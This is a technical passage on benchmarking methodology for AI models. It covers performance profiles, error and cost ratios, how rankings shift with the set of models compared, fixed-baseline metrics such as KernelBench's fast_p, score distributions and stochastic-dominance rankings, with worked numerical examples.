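The quality profile is the share of tasks on which *q* is at most τ. Since *q* is a ratio of two score differences, adding a constant to every score or changing the unit does not affect it. The best model has *q* = 0, a guesser has *q* = 1, and a model that does worse than guessing has a finite value above 1. If two models have accuracies of 0.98 and 0.90 on questions with four options, the weaker model has *q* = 0.11, so it falls short of the best model by 11% of that model's lead over guessing. For models above chance, *q* equals 1 minus the inverse of the corrected accuracy ratio, so it is the same measure on another scale. *q* still fails if the best model does no better than guessing.

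### Zero errors, and Dingle and Higham's remedy

The error ratio is undefined when the best model makes no mistakes. An analyst can set the best model's own ratio to 1, but every other model's ratio is then infinite, even for a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly. That model's ratio would be 1 if the best model had also made one mistake. The odds ratio has the same problem.

Numerical analysts have a related difficulty when they use performance profiles to compare the accuracy of algorithms. Rounding a number to standard double precision introduces a relative error of at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, a limit called the unit roundoff, *u*. The measured error of a whole vector can be far smaller than *u*. Higham (2013), in *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, gives the example of an exact result (1, 10⁻²²) and a computed result (1, 2 × 10⁻²²). The largest difference divided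 by the largest component is 10⁻²², although the second component is wrong by a factor of two.

Such tiny errors can dominate a profile, because they make the denominator of the performance ratio almost zero. Dingle and Higham (2011), in *Reducing the Influence of Tiny Normwise Relative Errors on Performance Profiles*, proposed to transform the errors before computing the ratios. An error of zero becomes a small positive floor *f*, typically *u*/20. Errors between 0 and *u* move linearly into the range from *f* to *u*, and larger errors stay as they are:

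$$e'=\begin{cases}f+\left(1-\dfrac{f}{u}\right)e & \text{if } e<u\\[4pt] e & \text{if } e\ge u\end{cases}$$

The transformation keeps the order of the errors, so the left end of the profile doesn't change. Two errors below *u* can now differ by a factor of at most *u*/*f*, which is 20 for the typical floor. Other floors can be chosen, and *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025), which compares solvers for simulated robots, uses *u*/50.

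Higham illustrates the effect with two algorithms and five problems. On one problem, Algorithm 1 has an error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and Algorithm 2 has an error of 10⁻¹⁶, so Algorithm 1's ratio is 400, which reflects a real loss of accuracy. On another, the errors are 9 × 10⁻²³ and 10⁻¹⁷, both below the unit roundoff, but Algorithm 2's ratio is about 111,000. Algorithm 2's curve is therefore the last to reach 1 in the original profile. After the transformation, Algorithm 2's largest ratio falls to about 9.5, while Algorithm 1's remains about 400.

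The remedy works less well for near-perfect accuracies. Suppose a task has 100 items and the best model makes no mistakes. The table shows the error ratios of models with one, two and five wrong answers under several rules, where *u* and *f* are numbers of items.

| Rule | 1 wrong | 2 wrong | 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| *u* = 1, *f* = *u*/20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| *u* = 3, *f* = *u*/20 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 33.3 |
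| *u* = 3, *f* = *u*/2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Add half an error to every count | 3 | 5 | 11 |

With the typical floor, a single wrong answer can still give a model a ratio of 20. Dingle and Higham had to limit the effect of errors many orders of magnitude below *u*, and a limit of 20 is strict by comparison. On a test with 100 items, the smallest nonzero error is already 1%, so the floor almost entirely determines the ratio.

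The unit roundoff is also a property of the computer's arithmetic and applies to every problem, whereas benchmarks have no shared limit. A tester could set *u* to the estimated number of items with a faulty answer key, but this number varies by task and is often unknown. And since the left end of the profile stays the same, one faulty item could still decide which model comes first.

For nearly solved tasks, the accuracy ratio is safer than the error ratio. If an error ratio is necessary, a floor close to *u* gives the most sensible results, and the analyst should show the profile for more than one floor.

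### Cost, tokens and time to a correct answer

Cost is the closest match to the computing time used in the original method, because it too has no upper limit and no finite value when a model never succeeds. Items also differ greatly in cost, as optimization problems do in running time. Krumdick and colleagues found that an average item from a task on faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as an MMLU question about world religions.

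Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define a cost that also works for models that succeed only some of the time. If one attempt at a problem costs *C* dollars on average and succeeds with probability *R*, a model needs an average of 1/*R* independent attempts, so

$$\text{cost-of-pass}=\frac{C}{R}$$

A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 10 cents. One that costs 30 cents per attempt and always succeeds has a cost-of-pass of 30 cents and a performance ratio of 3. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite, as a profile requires. The measure assumes that somebody can recognize a correct answer at no extra cost, which is more realistic for computer-checked proofs than for legal advice.

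Erol and colleagues also compute the lowest cost-of-pass among all models for each problem, which is the denominator of the performance ratio. They average it over problems and do not draw profiles, but their results for ten models from 2024 and early 2025 make one possible. Their published costs assume that a human expert takes over wherever that is cheaper, which keeps every value finite and limits the ratios. Treating each of their six datasets as a task gives these performance ratios for two of the models:

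| Dataset | Lowest cost | o3-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.000048 | 22.9 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $0.11 | 1 | 1.5 |
| BBQ (social bias) | $0.0062 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | $8.07 | 1.01 | 2.3 |
| MATH 500 (competition problems) | $0.21 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | $2.03 | 1 | 5.3 |

Llama-3.3-70B is never the cheapest model, but its curve is the first of the ten to reach 1, at τ = 6.2. The curve for o3-mini doesn't reach 1 until τ = 22.9 because of two-digit addition. The model costs only about a tenth of a cent on that task, so few users would care that the cheapest model costs less.

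Dingle and Higham's transformation is useful here because it lets a user specify which costs are too small to matter. With *u* at one cent and *f* at a twentieth of a cent, o3-mini's ratio for addition falls to 2.8. Its curve now reaches 1 at τ = 3.6, a lower τ than any other model's.

How much of a run to count depends on how people will use the model. Huang and colleagues distinguish the resources a solver uses until it first finds a good enough solution from those it uses in its entire run, which count as infinite if the final output isn't good enough. Suppose an agent writes a correct program after 10,000 tokens, keeps editing, and submits a broken one after 50,000. It needed 10,000 tokens by the first measure but failed by the second. The second measure is fairer if nobody checks the intermediate versions.

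*DecompGym* (2026), which has agents design algorithms for splitting up large optimization problems, records the time to first success. It plots how many of the 81 problems an agent solves within each time budget, with up to ten attempts per problem. This plot resembles Moré and Wild's data profile because its horizontal axis shows absolute time. *DecompGym* also reports mean times, but these include time spent on problems the agent never solved, so a model that fails quickly can have a low mean.

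Time and tokens can rank models differently. Across eleven models in *DecompGym*, the rank correlation between mean time and mean tokens was only 0.47. A model with a higher price per token can also cost less per problem, as Claude Fable 5 did compared with Claude Opus 5 in *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026). Fable 5 achieved 38 of a possible 40 improvements, compared with 33 for the best of the inexpensive models. Fable 5 cost about 18 times as much as that model, or about 16 times as much per improvement.

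Public leaderboards now report cost per task. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced new per-task metrics with version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, and its *Comparison of Models* lists each model's average dollars and minutes per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost per task against the score in unfamiliar interactive environments.

Dividing the average number of tokens used per problem by the success rate gives the number of tokens used per solved problem, provided the average includes failures. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports an average of 1.4 million tokens per problem on PutnamBench and a success rate of 54.7%, which works out to about 2.6 million tokens per proof. On the easier FATE-M, the figure is about 57,000. But averages over a whole suite are not enough for a performance profile.

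### Which ratio to use

The choice depends on what the reader of the profile wants to know.

| Question | Ratio | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| How many times as many correct answers does the best model give? | Accuracy ratio | Infinite at zero accuracy; at most 4 for four options unless a model scores below chance |
| How much larger is the best model's lead over guessing? | Accuracy ratio after correction for guessing | Erratic near chance and meaningless below it |
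| How many times as many mistakes must a user repair? | Error ratio | Undefined if the best model makes no mistakes |
| How far apart are the models if right and wrong answers count symmetrically? | Odds ratio | Undefined if the best model is perfect; infinite for a model with zero accuracy |
| How much more does a correct answer cost than with the cheapest model? | Ratio of cost-of-pass | Requires a way to recognize correct answers; tiny costs can dominate |
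| How much longer does a model take, or how many more tokens does it use, to succeed? | Ratio of time or tokens to first success | Ignores price, and any work after the first success |

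## Dependence on the models compared, and curves against a fixed reference

A performance ratio compares a model with the best model in the comparison pool, so a model's curve depends on the other models' results as well as its own. The stability results of Dolan and Moré don't cover this dependence, because removing a strong model from the pool can change the best result by a large factor on most tasks at once.

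### Five problems and three solvers

Gould and Scott constructed a small example in which removing solver A reverses the order of B and C. The table shows how much computation each solver needed on each problem, with its performance ratio in brackets. The last two columns give the ratios of B and C without A.

| Problem | A | B | C | B without A | C without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (2) | 1.5 (1.5) | 1 (1) | 1.5 | 1 |
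| 2 | 1 (1) | 1.2 (1.2) | 2 (2) | 1 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1 (1) | 4 (4) | 2 (2) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 (1) | 5 (5) | 20 (20) | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (2.5) | 20 (10) | 1 | 4 |

A is the best solver on four of the five problems, and its curve reaches 1 at τ = 2. The curves of B and C have these heights:

| τ | B with A | C with A | B without A | C without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
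| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When A is included in the comparison, B never comes first. A user who wants 60% of the problems solved as efficiently as possible would prefer C to B, because C's curve reaches 0.6 at τ = 2 and B's only at τ = 2.5. Removing A doesn't change B's or C's results, but B's curve then starts at 0.6 and is never below C's.

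Removing A multiplies both remaining ratios on a problem by the same factor, the old best cost divided by the new one. The ratios fall to a fifth on problem 4 and to a half on problem 3, and they stay the same on problem 1. C's cost on problem 4 is therefore four times B's with or without A. But the factor differs from problem to problem, so the ratios that drop below a given tolerance can belong mostly to one solver. Here B gains most, because A's low cost had kept B's ratios high on the problems where B was far ahead of C.

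Some features of a profile stay the same when the pool of models changes. If B is at least as good as C on every task, B's curve is never below C's in any pool. The height of the plateau at the right end also stays the same if the analyst keeps unsolved tasks in the denominator, because it depends only on how many tasks a model solved. Removing a model never lowers the remaining curves, so adding one never raises the existing curves.

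### The same reversal on 207 problems

Gould and Scott first noticed the effect in their own data on the 207 least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of the problems, diag was fastest on 34%, and mi35 had the fewest wins. Its curve was also the lowest for tolerances from 1 to 5, so mi35 looked like the worst of the three. After they removed ma97 and redrew the plot, mi35 was better than diag at every tolerance from 1 to 10.

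The win counts show how this could happen. If ties were rare, mi35 was fastest on only about 7% of the problems in the first plot. To match diag in a two-way comparison, it must have been faster than diag on roughly 70% or more of the problems that ma97 had won. The first plot did not count any of these as wins for mi35, because ma97 was faster still.

A reversal may mean that the test set contains many problems on which each solver behaves in the same way. In that case, Gould and Scott advise looking more closely at how the set was chosen. In their experience, however, reversals also occur without such a group of problems.

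They conclude that a profile shows which solver is most often within a given factor of the best, but not necessarily how two other solvers compare with each other. The second-highest curve therefore need not belong to the second-best model. This matters to anyone who can't use the leader, for example because it is too expensive or its weights are not available. Dolan and Moré had recommended profiles mainly for comparing several solvers, which is when this problem arises. With only two solvers, there is no third to affect the comparison.

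### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In voting theory, a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the order of two candidates never depends on whether a third is running. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied voting rules to benchmarks, with tasks as voters and models as candidates, and measured how often each rule breaks this condition. They used the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older language-understanding suites, with 30 and 22 systems respectively. Each run started with two random systems and added the others one at a time in random order. They counted how often a new system changed the existing ranking and averaged the counts over 50 runs.

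The mean score necessarily had a count of zero, because a system's mean depends only on its own scores. The Borda count, the counterpart of mean win rate, changed about 8 times in 28 additions on GLUE and 5.4 times in 20 on SuperGLUE, more than a quarter of the time on each. The plurality rule, which ranks systems by first-place share and so corresponds to a profile at τ = 1, changed 5.3 times on GLUE and 2.0 times on SuperGLUE. Rofin and colleagues did not test profiles at higher tolerances, but the five-problem example shows that these can also fail.

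Whether a failure matters depends on the question. Rofin and colleagues point out that the condition may be unrealistic because it ignores near-perfect substitutes. Suppose a developer releases a near-copy of a leading model that slightly outperforms the original on half of the tasks it used to win. A user who always picks the best model would now choose the original half as often, so its first-place share correctly falls by half. The drop would mislead only someone who took it as a measure of the original's quality. A slightly higher tolerance can prevent the drop. If the copy is never more than 5% ahead, the value of the original's curve at τ = 1.05 doesn't change.

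Leaderboards that add models every month face a larger problem, because a new model can change the order of two existing ones. Suppose model X is strong in programming, model Y is strong everywhere else, and a newcomer greatly outperforms X in programming but is mediocre otherwise. X's ratios on the programming tasks may rise above the tolerance, which lowers its curve there. Y's curve doesn't fall, because its ratios on those tasks were already above the tolerance. Y can therefore overtake X even though neither model has changed, and a profile from June can't be compared with one from December unless both use the same pool. Anyone who publishes a profile should list the models in the pool and keep the underlying scores so that others can redraw it.

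### Removing the leader, and comparing in pairs

Gould and Scott suggest finding the second-best solver by removing the best one, redrawing the profile, and repeating this until only two solvers remain. On a larger set of solvers for the same least-squares study, this confirmed mi35 as the runner-up and ranked another solver, rif, higher than the first profile had. The user must choose a range of tolerances over which to identify the "best" solver at each step, and a different range may produce a different order. The method also requires *n* − 1 plots for *n* models.

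Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam (2018), in *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, consider this impractical when there are many solvers, for instance when each setting of a parameter counts as a separate solver, so they average the successive profiles into a single plot. In each round they remove the solver with the most wins, or the one with the smallest total of ratios, from the set that determines the best result. A removed solver keeps its ratio of 1 on the problems it won. In Gould and Scott's example, the averaged curves rank A first, B second and C last.

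The averaged heights are harder to interpret because they are no longer shares of problems. B's height at τ = 2, for example, is 0.7, the average of 0.4 with A and 1 without it. The order of the models can still depend on whether the leader is included, although Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam state a theorem to the contrary and support it with a constructed case. Suppose A is best on three of five tasks, with B second on all three, and C is best on the other two. At τ = 1, C's averaged height is 0.4 and B's is 0.3, but if A is removed, B leads by 0.6 to 0.4.

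Profiles that compare only two models at a time avoid this problem. The height of B's curve is the share of tasks on which B costs at most τ times as much as C, and no other model can affect it. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that speed up scientific code, also compares models only in pairs, but by the ratio of their speeds on the programs that both solve. On its machine-learning programs, for example, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K2.7 were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.97. This ratio leaves out programs that either model failed, so failures don't count against a model as they would in a two-model profile.

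The 120 pairwise comparisons among 16 models do not always give a ranking, because the results can form a cycle. Suppose three models score 1, 2 and 3 on one task, 3, 1 and 2 on another, and 2, 3 and 1 on a third, where lower is better. Then the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two of the three tasks. On SuperGLUE, Rofin and colleagues found no system that beat all the others in pairwise comparisons with equal task weights. When they ranked the systems with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a system beats and how many beat it, adding new systems again changed the order, though less often than under Borda.

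### KernelBench and fast_p

The other solution is to divide by a fixed reference, which stays the same when models are added or removed. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPU kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. A model receives working code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and must write a faster version with the same output. The suite has 100 tasks with a single operation, 100 with a sequence of operations and 50 with a complete network. The evaluation compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs and measures both running times.

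The main metric is fast_p, the fraction of tasks on which the model's code is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline:

$$\text{fast}_p(A)=\frac{\text{number of tasks with correct code and } T_{\text{ref}}/T_A>p}{m}$$

Here *T*<sub>ref</sub> is the baseline's running time and *T*<sub>A</sub> is the running time of the model's code. A speedup above *p* means that the model's code took less than 1/*p* times as long as the baseline. Apart from the strict inequality, fast_p is the height of a performance profile at τ = 1/*p*, with the baseline in place of the best model. Because a model can beat the baseline, this curve can be above zero at tolerances below 1, where an ordinary profile is zero. At *p* = 0, fast_p is the share of tasks with correct code, which corresponds to the profile's plateau.

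In the original experiments, each model had one attempt per task. The table shows fast_1 for four of the seven models, measured against PyTorch's ordinary "eager" mode and against `torch.compile`, which first translates the code into a more efficient form. Level 1 contains the single operations, level 2 the sequences, and level 3 the complete networks.

| Model | Eager, level 1 | Eager, level 2 | Eager, level 3 | Compiled, level 1 | Compiled, level 2 | Compiled, level 3 |
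|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 28% | 19% | 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 4% |

The compiled baseline was easier to beat on level 1, because `torch.compile` adds overhead to every run that can outweigh the gain on small kernels. The order of the models also depended on the baseline. On level 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead of GPT-4o in eager mode and behind it in compiled mode. On level 3, GPT-4o went from last place to a tie for first, although this was a change of only two tasks out of 50.

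These figures are now out of date. Even in the original study, DeepSeek R1's result on level 2 rose from 36% to 72% when the model could revise its code after seeing error messages and timings. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists three systems with fast_1 between 98% and 100% on that level, so the original threshold no longer separates them. Their mean speedups range from 2.69 to 3.55, and the system with the highest mean has the lowest fast_1 of the three.

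Part of this success may come from an easy baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) lets PyTorch use TF32, a faster, lower-precision number format, and checks the outputs more strictly. GPT-5.5's overall speedup fell from 1.43 under the standard procedure to 0.88, and none of the seven models tested was faster than PyTorch on average at any level. Both the baseline and the checks changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

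### References in the benchmarks of 2026

Several benchmarks have since adopted fast_p, or a close variant, with other baselines. *GPUPHYSBENCH* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) times agents' physics simulation code against optimized code written by experts. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents complete scientific programs to speed up and uses the originals as the baseline. *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same with existing kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first correct solution that Claude Fable 5 submitted for each of its 26 tasks. The table shows one of the strongest results under each baseline.

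| Baseline | Tasks | Model | Share of tasks by speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' optimized code | 50 | Claude Opus 5 | 66% above 0.5; 22% above 0.9; 0% above 1.05 |
| Original scientific programs | 32 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% at 1.25 or more; 72% at 2 or more |
| Existing Ascend kernels | 17 | Claude Opus 5 | 100% above 1; 41% above 2 |
| Fable 5's first correct solution | 26 | GPT-6 Astra | 96% above 1; 88% above 1.5; 58% above 2 |

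The height of such a curve is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline. Claude Opus 5 improved all of the existing Ascend kernels, but neither it nor any of the other five models in the physics comparison beat the experts' code by more than 5% on any task.

The order of models can change along the curve, as in an ordinary profile. In the physics benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 88% of the tasks and Qwen 3.8 Max passed 52%. Qwen reached half the experts' speed on more tasks than Gemini (34% to 28%), but Gemini reached 0.9 times their speed on more tasks than Qwen (16% to 14%). Among the scientific programs, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra both reached a speedup of 1.25 on 75% of the tasks, but Terra reached a speedup of 2 on 25%, compared with 53% for Astra.

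The results against Fable 5's solutions show the same effect. These are the shares when the models had no expert advice on how to design the kernels:

| Model | fast_1 | fast_1.5 | fast_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.4% | 38.5% | 26.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.4% | 38.5% | 19.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.4% | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 38.5% | 23.1% |

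Claude Opus 4.8 is last at *p* = 1 and third at *p* = 2, but it ranks second by the geometric mean of its speedups, at 1.38 compared with 1.31 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gaps at *p* = 1 are small, since 3.8 points corresponds to one task.

With expert advice, GLM-5.3's fast_1 fell to 61.5% while its fast_2 rose to 34.6%. The advice would have looked harmful to that model if only fast_1 were reported, and helpful if only fast_2 were.

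A model's solution is useful as a baseline because it is harder to beat than a simple PyTorch version. The PyTorch versions of these tasks took about 18 times as long as Fable 5's first solutions, by the geometric mean, so nearly any correct kernel would probably have beaten them, and fast_1 would mostly have measured correctness. The stored solutions also stay the same when newer models arrive. But they are Fable 5's first successful solutions, not its best. Where Fable 5 happened to begin with a slow design, the baseline is easy for every competitor to beat, and a second run of Fable 5 would have made it easy to beat on different tasks.

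### What a fixed reference leaves open

Curves against a fixed reference satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, because each curve depends only on one model and the reference. Liu and colleagues had results for 16 agents but had not finished the runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they add it, the 16 existing curves will not change, but profiles measured against the best agent might.

The choice of baseline can still decide the order, as solver A could, because the results on each task are divided by a number that differs from task to task. Liu and colleagues recalculated their main score, the average share of running time saved, against versions of the programs in which only the configuration had changed. Each agent's score fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had led GLM-5.3 by 40.1 to 39.7, but with the new baseline it trailed by 37.7 to 38.3. These two agents are too close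 for a single run to separate them anyway.

A baseline also has to leave room for improvement. Some benchmarks supply an ordinary and an optimized solution for each task. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) argues that the optimized solution should be reliably faster, since otherwise the tests may also be unable to detect an improvement in a model's code. Li and colleagues considered a score based on the hardware's theoretical speed limit but rejected it, because the estimated limit assumes a particular way of doing the calculation. On one task, models found methods that needed less computation and ran faster than the estimated limit, and some of the resulting scores were above 1 or negative.

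Thresholds near 1 need care because running times vary. Sun and colleagues timed their unchanged expert code 13 or 14 times per task and found a typical variation of 0.9% and a maximum of 3.0%, so they set the top threshold at 1.05. *HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim and colleagues, 2026) counts any speedup of at least 1.0 as a success at its lowest threshold, so code that a model returns unchanged would pass whenever it happened to run no slower than the original.

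Their results suggest that most successes are of this marginal kind. For ordinary single-threaded programs, the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts is both correct and fast enough was between 0.67 and 0.72 for the three models at a threshold of 1.0, and between 0.10 and 0.17 at 1.5. A comparison at *p* = 1 would thus depend mostly on improvements that few users would notice.

A baseline goes out of date as models improve. Anyone who has the speedup for every task can raise *p* and redraw all the curves without new runs, as Ouyang and colleagues anticipated. A new baseline requires new timings on the same hardware. DeepSeek R1's level 2 kernels had a fast_1 of 36% on one Nvidia GPU and 47% on another, so the reference is fixed only for a given machine.

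### Score distributions

The methods so far all divide one result by another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compares scores with absolute thresholds instead. It evaluates programs that learn by trial and error, for example to play Atari games. Each program learns every game in several independent runs. Because points in different games are not comparable, the paper rescales each game's scores linearly so that a player acting at random gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

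Their score distribution counts single runs, not whole tasks. With *m* tasks and *N* runs on each,

$$S_A(x)=\frac{\text{number of runs with a normalized score above } x}{mN}$$

Agarwal and colleagues also call these curves performance profiles, which can cause confusion. Their curves fall from left to right, and *x* is a score, not a tolerance. Each model's curve is calculated without using any other model's results, so adding models cannot change an existing curve.

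An older version first averages the runs on each task and then plots the share of tasks above *x*. The results can differ considerably when runs vary a lot. If half of the runs on a game score 0 and half score 1, the older version counts the whole game as above 0.4 because the average is 0.5, while the newer one counts only half of it. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to count runs because this gives an unbiased estimate of the underlying distribution and limits the effect of one extraordinary run on the curve's height to 1/(*mN*) instead of 1/*m*. They also draw bootstrap bands around the curves to show the uncertainty.

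As with accuracies, the area under the curve equals the mean if no score is negative, since each run contributes a strip as long as its score. This holds even when some scores are above 1. A negative score breaks the rule because it contributes no strip to the right of zero, although it lowers the mean. The general formula subtracts a second area to the left of zero:

$$\text{mean score of }A=\int_0^\infty S_A(x)\,dx-\int_{-\infty}^0\bigl(1-S_A(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

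For three runs with scores of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the first area is 2/3 and the second is 1/6, and their difference is the mean, 1/2. In language-model tests, the second area is nonzero when scores are corrected for guessing and a model does worse than guessing.

The curve shows whether a high mean comes from many tasks or only a few. Two of the programs that Agarwal and colleagues examined, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. That one game out of 55 adds more than 0.9 to each program's mean, nearly as much as playing all 55 games at human level would, but it raises the curve by at most 1/55 at any threshold. If one program's curve is never below another's, its mean and all its quantiles are at least as high. In large suites, however, the curves usually cross. Those of DreamerV2 and M-IQN cross several times below *x* = 8, and IQN's curve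 is higher than Rainbow's above *x* = 2 but lower below it. Ranking such programs requires a further criterion, such as one of the area scores that condense a curve into a number.

The scores set to 0 and 1 are again a fixed reference, and a poor choice can distort the comparison. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games, researchers had often divided scores by those of PPO, a standard learning method. A few games then produced very large values, which mostly determined the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using each game's estimated lowest and highest possible scores instead. Choosing the two points is easy for accuracy, because guessing and a perfect score provide them and no model has to serve as a reference.

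### What absolute scores leave out

Without a comparison to the best model, a low score could mean a weak model or a hard task. Suppose one task is a set of research problems, and a model solves 20% of them. In the model's score distribution, this task counts against it at every threshold from 0.2 upward, whether the best model solves 20% or 90%. A performance profile gives the model a ratio of 1 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Only the second case gives a user who has to choose one of the available models a reason to pick a different one.

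Score distributions don't show which score belongs to which task, so they can also hide the fact that one model beats another on most tasks. Suppose model A scores 0.1 on the first of ten tasks, 0.2 on the second, and so on up to 1.0. Model B scores 1.0 on the first task and 0.1 less than A on each of the others. Both models have the same ten scores in a different order, so their curves and means are identical, although A is better on nine of the ten tasks. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the average probability of improvement, which is the chance that one program beats another on a randomly chosen task. Here it would be 0.9 in A's favor, but it would not show that A's single loss is nine times as large as each of its wins.

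## Ranking models from their curves

A leaderboard needs an order, and sometimes the curves already provide one. If model A's score distribution is never below model B's, A has first-order stochastic dominance over B:

$$S_A(x)\ge S_B(x)\quad\text{for every score }x$$

In other words, A's lowest score is at least as high as B's lowest, A's second-lowest is at least as high as B's second-lowest, and so on. Users may value an extra point differently, for instance because some need an accuracy above 0.9. As long as no user prefers a lower score to a higher one, A's average value to each user is at least as high as B's, so users can rank the two models without a single summary number.

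This definition of dominance also applies to performance profiles. In the five-task cost example, C's curve dominates A's, while B's curve crosses both. But unlike dominance between score distributions, dominance between profiles can depend on which others are in the comparison. In Gould and Scott's example, solver B's curve dominated solver C's only after solver A was removed.

### Second-order dominance

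When two curves cross, some users may still agree on which model is better. A has second-order stochastic dominance over B if, for every share *p*, the average of A's worst *p* percent of scores is at least as high as the same average for B. An equivalent condition compares the areas under the cumulative distribution functions:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{x}F_A(z)\,dz\le\int_{-\infty}^{x}F_B(z)\,dz\quad\text{for every }x$$

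All risk-averse users, those who value an extra point at least as much at a low score as at a high one, can then agree on A. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, and second-order dominance implies that A's mean is at least as high as B's, since *p* can be 100.

Consistent has second-order dominance over Specialist, although the two invented models have equal means. The worst three of Specialist's twelve scores average 0.49, while Consistent's worst three average 0.68. Consistent's average remains higher as more tasks are included, until both models reach 0.70 over all twelve. Users who can choose a different model for each dataset aren't risk-averse in this sense, and they may prefer Specialist for its scores of about 0.90.

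Ranking models by their mean score minus its standard deviation across tasks can contradict even first-order dominance. Suppose one model scores 0.5 on every task, and another scores 0.5 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.9 on the rest. The second model is never worse, yet its mean minus its standard deviation is 0.43, compared with 0.5 for the first. Subtracting the average shortfall below the mean instead avoids this problem, giving 0.525 for the second model and 0.5 for the first.

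### Dominance tests on language models

Second-order dominance often fails as well. A model with the higher mean and the lowest single score neither dominates nor is dominated. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far two models are from dominance. With *Q<sub>A</sub>(p)* for the quantile of model A's scores at height *p*, the first-order violation ratio is

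$$\varepsilon(A,B)=\frac{\int_0^1\max\bigl(0,\,Q_B(p)-Q_A(p)\bigr)^2\,dp}{\int_0^1\bigl(Q_B(p)-Q_A(p)\bigr)^2\,dp}$$

The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A. The second-order version replaces each quantile with the integral of all quantiles up to *p*. With Consistent as A and Specialist as B, the first-order ratio is exactly 0.5 and the second-order ratio is 0.

To rank several models, Nitsure and colleagues average each model's violation ratios over all its rivals, test every pair for a statistically significant difference, and combine the results with a Borda count. They applied this method to 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions. They scored each answer against an expected one with eight automatic metrics, converted each score to a percentile among all models' answers on that metric, and took the geometric mean of the answer's eight percentiles. Each model's distribution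 thus consists of 5,000 answer scores rather than a few dozen task scores.

Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last in the dominance rankings. Nitsure and colleagues explain that mean win rate counts wins but ignores how bad the worst answers are. They checked the rankings against ChatGPT's ratings of the same answers, which the dataset's creators, Jiang and colleagues, had already collected. The second-order ranking from the automatic metrics had a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75 with the ranking from ChatGPT's ratings, while mean win rate agreed poorly with the ChatGPT ranking. This check somewhat favors their method, because they also used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's ratings into a ranking.

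The choice between first and second order mattered less in the other experiment, which measured the toxicity of text from five models. On the full set of prompts, both orders gave the same ranking, with MPT-30B as the least toxic model and Llama 2 70B as the most toxic.

These rankings also depend on the comparison pool. A new model changes the percentiles, the average violation ratios and the Borda count.

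Combining the metrics first can hide how they occur together. One model's answers might be either accurate but rude or polite but wrong, while another's are either both accurate and polite or neither. The two models could still have identical distributions on each separate metric. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) developed a test that compares all metrics jointly and used it to compare language models. The test relies on the fact that one model dominates another in this stricter sense if their answers can be paired so that the first model's answer is at least as good on every metric in every pair.

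### The area under the profile

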